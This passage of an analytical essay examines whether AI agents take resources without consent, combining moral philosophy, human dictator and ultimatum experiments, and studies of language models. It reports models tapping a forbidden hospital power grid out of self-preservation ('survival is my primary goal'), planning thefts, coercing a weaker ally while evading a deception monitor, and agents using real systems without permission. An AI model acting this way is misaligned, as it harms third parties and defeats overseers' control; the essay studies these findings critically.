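A second commenter proposed that the shared answer would be to exclude powerless sentient beings from moral concern and exploit them without limit. Critch doubted this. He suggested that sentient beings generally want some insurance against becoming powerless themselves, so they would want a norm of mercy and expect others to want it too. He was less sure of this than of his conclusion about stealing, and he hoped that powerful beings would follow the norm but did not predict that they would. The commenter replied that no powerful outsider has come to stop suffering on Earth, and that the first aliens we meet will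 probably be expansionist.

The insurance argument resembles the reason Assadi gives for expecting middling AI systems to defend human property, and similarly, it works only on agents that think they might one day need protection. Chakrabarti (2025) tries to persuade even a very strong system that it might. In an open letter to future AI systems, which revises an earlier letter by other writers, he argues that respecting property and sparing weaker beings would signal to future partners that the system can be trusted. He makes an exception for a system that is certain of its future supremacy, but gives several reasons to doubt that any system could be. It might meet stronger aliens, or be in a simulation that tests its behaviour. Because signals can't travel faster than light, it also couldn't fully control agents it had sent far away, and these might develop different goals and threaten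 it.

The point about distant agents is the least speculative of these, because even today an AI agent that delegates work can't be sure that its sub-agents will do what it intended. But a small chance of a very bad outcome can also be a reason against restraint. The system might worry that the beings it spares will build a rival, and decide that taking everything now is safer. Chakrabarti's argument can therefore give a powerful agent some reason for restraint, but it doesn't show that restraint is the agent's best choice.

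One commenter asked what would stop a vast coalition of advanced minds from treating people as we treat coding agents or mitochondria. Critch's argument doesn't guarantee that the coalition would count people as agents with boundaries. Kant and Scanlon would say the coalition should do so if people can set ends and weigh reasons, whether or not it has any use for them.

### The sub-agent case

In the sub-agent case, an orchestrating agent ends the run of a sub-agent that is making no progress and takes back its compute. If both serve the same principal, this isn't stealing by Critch's definition. The sub-agent received its compute on terms that allow a recall, so taking it back violates nobody's expectations. Another commenter similarly noted that Dai's coding agents currently have no resource boundaries or rights for him to violate. Dai's everyday practice is therefore compatible with a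 strong norm against stealing.

Suppose instead that the sub-agent belongs to an outside contractor and runs on compute that the contractor paid for. The sub-agent may be unable to resist, but the contractor can sue, cancel its services or warn other customers. Hume's exception doesn't apply, because the contractor can make the orchestrator's principal feel the effects of its resentment. Gauthier's proviso also forbids the orchestrator from taking the compute, since it would gain only by making the contractor worse off. The orchestrator may still stop sending the sub-agent work.

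The theories disagree most if the sub-agent has compute and aims of its own and doesn't act on anyone's behalf. Hume would ask the orchestrator only to be gentle, perhaps by saving the sub-agent's state before taking its machines. On Gauthier's view, the sub-agent is safe only while it is worth cooperating with, and the orchestrator has decided that it isn't. For Kant and Scanlon, its protection depends on whether it can set its own ends or respond to reasons, which it might do well even if it were bad at coding. Carlsmith doesn't think it would necessarily have to be conscious. He tentatively guesses that agency, cognitive sophistication and whether it would have been a good partner in other circumstances all matter.

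If the sub-agent does have such standing, its lack of progress is a reason to advise it, offer to buy its compute or give the task to another agent. Taking its compute would need a stronger justification than taking most other resources, because without compute the sub-agent couldn't even object. Asking first takes the orchestrator almost no effort, and a sub-agent that knows it is stuck may well agree to sell.

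## How people and AI agents behave when they can take

An agent that can take what it wants may not ask first, even when asking is easy. Economists have studied people in this position for decades, using games in which one player controls another's money, and researchers have recently begun to put language models in similar ones. The experiments with people are simpler and much better understood, and they give a rough idea of what the weaker party gains from being able to refuse.

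### What a veto is worth

In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the first player decides the split and the second can't veto it.

Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) pooled 75 results from ultimatum games and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average, while responders rejected 16% of offers. People give less in dictator games, where the recipient cannot reject the offer. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, puts the usual share at about 20%, and Engel (2011), in a survey of more than a hundred dictator experiments, puts it at 28%. The power to reject an offer therefore seems to add 12 to 20 percentage points to the weaker player's share, although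 the pooled experiments also differed in other ways.

Even a proposer who cares only about money has a reason to offer more when the other player can refuse. Suppose he has $10 to divide and expects a responder to reject $2 half the time but $4 only one time in ten. Offering $2 earns him $4 on average, and offering $4 earns him $5.40. Dictators give about 20% even though the recipient can't refuse, so some of the ultimatum offer is probably generosity or a wish to look generous.

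A responder's veto in the ultimatum game is weaker than an owner's right to refuse. A responder who rejects an offer is left with nothing, while a laboratory that refuses to rent out a night's compute keeps the compute. Responders who reject a low offer give up money to punish the proposer, which owners don't have to do, so the game may understate how much an owner gains from a right to refuse. The game also involves no taking, because the money doesn't belong to either player until they agree.

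### Adding an option to take

List changed the dictator game so that dictators could take money as well as give it, and ran it with undergraduates at the University of Maryland in 2005. In the baseline version, every player received $5 and dictators received another $5, which they could share with an anonymous partner. In the other versions, dictators could also take some or all of the partner's $5. In the last version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour, $10 for the dictator and $5 for the partner.

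| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average result for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | Gained $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | Gained $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | Lost $2.48 |
| The same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | Lost $1.00 |

Letting dictators take a single dollar halved the share who gave anything. If people gave because they disliked unequal outcomes, the new option should not have changed what givers did, since every split they could choose before was still available. List suggests that players infer from the set of options which social norm applies. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice when a dictator can only give, but it looks restrained when she can also take. Alternatively, players may have read the option to take as a sign that they were entitled to all the money.

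Nicholas Bardsley ran a similar experiment earlier, published in 2008 as *Dictator Game Giving*. In the version closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two, and they too became less willing to give. Bardsley concluded that giving in these games may be partly an artefact of the experiment.

The version with earned money bears more directly on property. When both players had worked for their money, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 of 47 took anything. Partners couldn't veto the dictator's choice, and dictators were anonymous, so fear of retaliation can't explain their restraint. Later experimenters kept the possible final payoffs the same but varied how much a dictator had to take to reach them. Partners tended to end up with more when the dictator had to take more. People seem to treat taking as worse than failing to give, even when the final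 payoffs are the same.

The sums were small, and the partners were other students. Dictators in List's experiment also had no reason to think they would use $5 better than their partners would, so the results don't measure how people behave when they believe they are more capable than the other person.

### Owners who can destroy what they would lose

Ronald Bosman and Frans van Winden gave the weaker player a different kind of protection in their power-to-take game (2002). Both players first earned money through a computer task. One of them, the "take authority", then announced what share of the other's earnings he would take. The other player could destroy any part of her own earnings before he took that share of what was left.

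Suppose the owner has earned $10 and the taker claims 60%. If she destroys everything, she loses the $4 she would have kept and he loses $6. If he claims 90%, destroying everything loses him $9 and her only $1. The more he claims, the less it costs her to retaliate. An owner who cared only about money would never destroy money if she could keep some of it, so a taker who expected this would claim nearly everything.

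In about 40 pairs, takers claimed a little under 60% on average. Roughly a fifth of owners destroyed some of their earnings, and nearly all of those destroyed everything. Owners were more likely to destroy earnings if they reported more irritation and contempt, or if they had expected the taker to claim less. The second pattern fits the idea that people react to a taking partly because it upsets their expectations.

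The power to destroy restrained the takers only partly, and when owners used it, both players lost. A right to refuse would have protected the owner better, because she would have kept her $10. A weaker AI agent might have similar protection, since it may be able to delete its data before a stronger agent arrives, even if it can't keep that agent off its machines. But the threat of deletion works only if the stronger agent believes it, perhaps because it expects the weaker one to act out of something like anger.

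### A battery and a hospital's power

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tested whether language models would take a resource their instructions forbade. Four copies of one model played agents that had to stay alive for 13 turns. Each agent used one unit of power a turn and could draw more from a shared battery or take ten units at a time from a city grid. The instructions said the grid powered hospitals and homes, and that tapping it harmed people and was "a major ethical violation". Agents could also talk, meet and give one another power.

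An agent needed 12.5 units to survive. In the scarce condition each began with 10, and the battery held another 10, so all four could live if each drew 2.5. In the abundant condition each began with 30 and needed nothing more. Mohammadi and Yavari ran 11 models from 2024 and 2025 ten times in each condition. Eight of them show the range:

| Model | Grid taps per run, abundant power | Grid taps per run, scarce power | Agents alive at the end, scarce power |
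|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |

The agents' need for power explains little of this. Even in the scarce condition, four taps per run, one for each agent, would have kept them all alive. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36, and it averaged nearly 25 when its agents needed no extra power. In one run from a condition between these two, an agent on turn 4 of 13 held 17 units and needed about ten. It wrote that tapping the grid was "ethically questionable, but survival is my primary goal", and a turn later it called its 16 units dangerously low. It could have worked out by subtraction that it had enough,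 so an agent that pleads necessity can be wrong about what it needs.

The agents that didn't touch the grid often died, though they could have survived. Some seem to have drawn more than their share from the battery, so others ran out. Agents of every model rarely gave each other power.

Mohammadi and Yavari then tried to change the behaviour of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B. After an agent tapped the grid, the program added a line to its next prompt describing a strong feeling of guilt and an impulse to put things right. After an agent cooperated, a similar line described satisfaction. In the scarce condition, taps fell from 36.0 to 8.2 for Gemini and from 31.3 to 6.9 for Qwen. When the program also recorded each episode of guilt in the agent's memory, they fell to 5.7 and 3.9. The guilt messages appeared only after a tap, so they could hardly prevent an agent's first one. Qwen's final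 figure is close to one tap per agent, so the messages may mostly have stopped agents from tapping again.

In another version, the instructions told agents at the outset that they would feel guilty if they tapped the grid. Mohammadi and Yavari describe this as far less effective, which was true for Qwen in the scarce condition (20.8 taps). But for Gemini it worked about as well as the guilt messages when power was scarce (8.5 taps against 8.2), and for both models it worked better than the guilt messages without memory when power was abundant.

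The instructions may have encouraged taking. They described the grid as forbidden, but they also listed tapping it under "Allowed Actions", gave survival as the agent's primary goal and directed agents to act rather than wait for a perfect agreement. List's dictators changed their behaviour when taking appeared among their options, and a model might similarly read a listed action as permitted. The agents also had no way to ask the people who depended on the grid, so the experiment tested whether agents would obey a prohibition, not whether they would have asked for permission if they could.

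### Scarce food and simulated owners

In *Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), one language model played a robot servant, and another played two humans, the robot's owner and another resident. All three characters were trapped in a town and needed to eat, and no new food would arrive.

In the main runs, each character began with 15 units of food, and Chen and colleagues ran each of five models three times. An automated judge found no thefts by any of the models, but it recorded an average of 4.33 violations per run for DeepSeek-R1, mostly spying on other characters. On average, the robots died after one to three days with eight to twelve units of food uneaten, so it is hard to treat their choices as considered responses to hunger.

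Thefts appeared when Chen and colleagues made the shares extremely unequal. The robot had no food, its owner had 10 units and the other resident had 100. In these runs, the judge assessed only the robot's plan for the first day, ten times for each of three models. It counted 17 thefts in DeepSeek-R1's plans, two in the plans of a small OpenAI model and none in DeepSeek-V3's. With an added prompt about ethics, the judge found no violations in any model's plans. In a separate set of runs, adversarial prompts produced many violations, including thefts, in all four models tested.

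These counts show what models planned to do, and none of the robots carried out the plans. The instructions also steered the model towards theft by stating that avoiding death was always its top priority and that, morality aside, it could get food by robbing or stealing. A starving robot that takes a little from someone with 100 units might have a case under the right of necessity, if robots can have such a right, but the judge counted stealing without checking whether the robot had requested food first. The effect of the ethics prompt is more useful, because with it the same models in the same situation stopped planning to steal.

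### Pressure on a weaker ally

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight more recent models play a game about coerced transfer. The models took the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, such as making an offer, conceding, applying economic pressure or appealing to an institution.

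Adl and Williams counted military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and threats to leave an alliance as escalation. In the English-language games, players escalated in 10.7% of their choices under a neutral prompt, 28.6% when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, and 10.9% when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. All eight models escalated more under the coercion prompt, though Claude Opus 4.7 changed very little and Kimi K2.6 changed most.

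The escalation rate in this game includes defensive moves as well as taking. It covers all six roles, so Denmark adds to it by moving ships to defend Greenland. Some of the rise may therefore come from weaker players resisting, as one would expect from people who hear that a stronger ally might seize their territory.

The exact rates are unreliable because the analysis appears to include games that the models didn't play. Adl and Williams labelled 317 of the 2,572 English games as the output of a mock program, but the number of choices they analysed matches the full 2,572 games. If the mock games were spread evenly across the prompts, they couldn't account for the whole rise from 10.7% to 28.6%.

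The problem is worse for the finding that the United States acquired concessions peacefully in 58 games. Of these, 49 were in Danish or Chinese, and the check labeled no games in either language as real. A concession from Denmark alone could also count as peaceful acquisition, even if nobody had asked Greenland. An agent that buys a resource from someone with no authority to sell it hasn't obtained consent, even if the deal was peaceful.

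Adl and Williams describe one game in which Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, chose coercive actions while citing legal norms in its written reasons. It told few lies, so someone who monitored it only for deception would probably have missed the coercion.

### Generous models and better bargainers

Mei and colleagues (2024) had versions of ChatGPT play standard economic games, including the dictator and ultimatum games, and compared their choices with those of tens of thousands of people. The models tended to be more generous than the average person. Overall, they acted as if maximising the average of their own payoff and their partner's.

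That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the same rule would lead an agent to take a resource whenever it could get more out of it than the holder would lose. The usual dictator game can't reveal this, since a dictator who takes a dollar gains exactly what the partner loses. A better test would let the model turn the partner's $5 into $8 for itself, and check whether it behaved differently if the partner had said no.

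A stronger model may also gain at a weaker one's expense without taking anything. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025), models bargained with each other as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Stronger models tended to get better deals for the side they represented, and some agents spent more than their budgets allowed. Each side could refuse a deal, so neither took anything from the other. But a person represented by a weak agent may pay more for the same goods and never learn that a better agent would have saved her money.

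### From role-play to deployed agents

A model in a survival game may treat the game as fiction, since the prompt assigns it the role of Agent Alpha and its choices don't cut power to any real hospital. It could therefore take more freely than it would with real tools, much as people who bluff and steal in board games don't do so at work. The game could also understate how much a model would take, because a model that recognises an ethics test may behave better than it would unobserved.

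For this reason, the rates are poor forecasts of how deployed agents will behave. Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped the grid in 69% of its turns, but that is no reason to expect a deployed agent to steal that often. Comparisons within one game are more reliable because the fictional scenario stays the same while the prompt changes. In all three simulations, wording had a large effect on some models. The models also differed widely from one another, and the survival tests used models that developers have since replaced.

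Deployed agents are usually trying to finish a user's task rather than save a life, and unlike the agents at the grid, they can often ask somebody before they act. Those differences should reduce taking, but an agent may also treat someone else's system as just another means of finishing the task.

In 2026, agents under test used real systems without permission from the owners. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and an independent investigation by the evaluator METR, both from August, describe one case, and Anthropic disclosed others in July. These cases show that models can take things outside stories, but not how often deployed agents would do so.

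### What developers tell their agents

Developers' written rules mostly reject taking resources without consent. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should not seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, or harm third parties on a principal's behalf. It should also stay within the scope of what it has been asked and authorised to do, and avoid high-stakes actions that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked.

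The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models from pursuing their own goals, such as accumulating compute, data or credentials. For longer tasks, the model and the user should agree on a scope that covers, for example, acceptable costs and side effects, and the model should check with the user before going beyond it.

Both companies also limit paternalism. Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing but to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. OpenAI wants its models to point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, then leave the decision to the user. Under either document, the agent in the savings case could warn the owner about her investment but couldn't move the money without her authority.

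The emergency case is less clear. Anthropic wants Claude to strongly favour conventional behaviour by default, and to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own, because Claude may know little about the wider situation, someone may be deceiving it, and many copies may repeat the same mistake. These reasons carry some weight for an agent on a hospital ward. An agent that followed this advice would call a nurse and contact the delivery company before it touched the robot's battery. If nobody answered and the patient had two minutes of power left, the default would still discourage the agent from using the battery, even though the law of necessity would probably excuse a person who did so.
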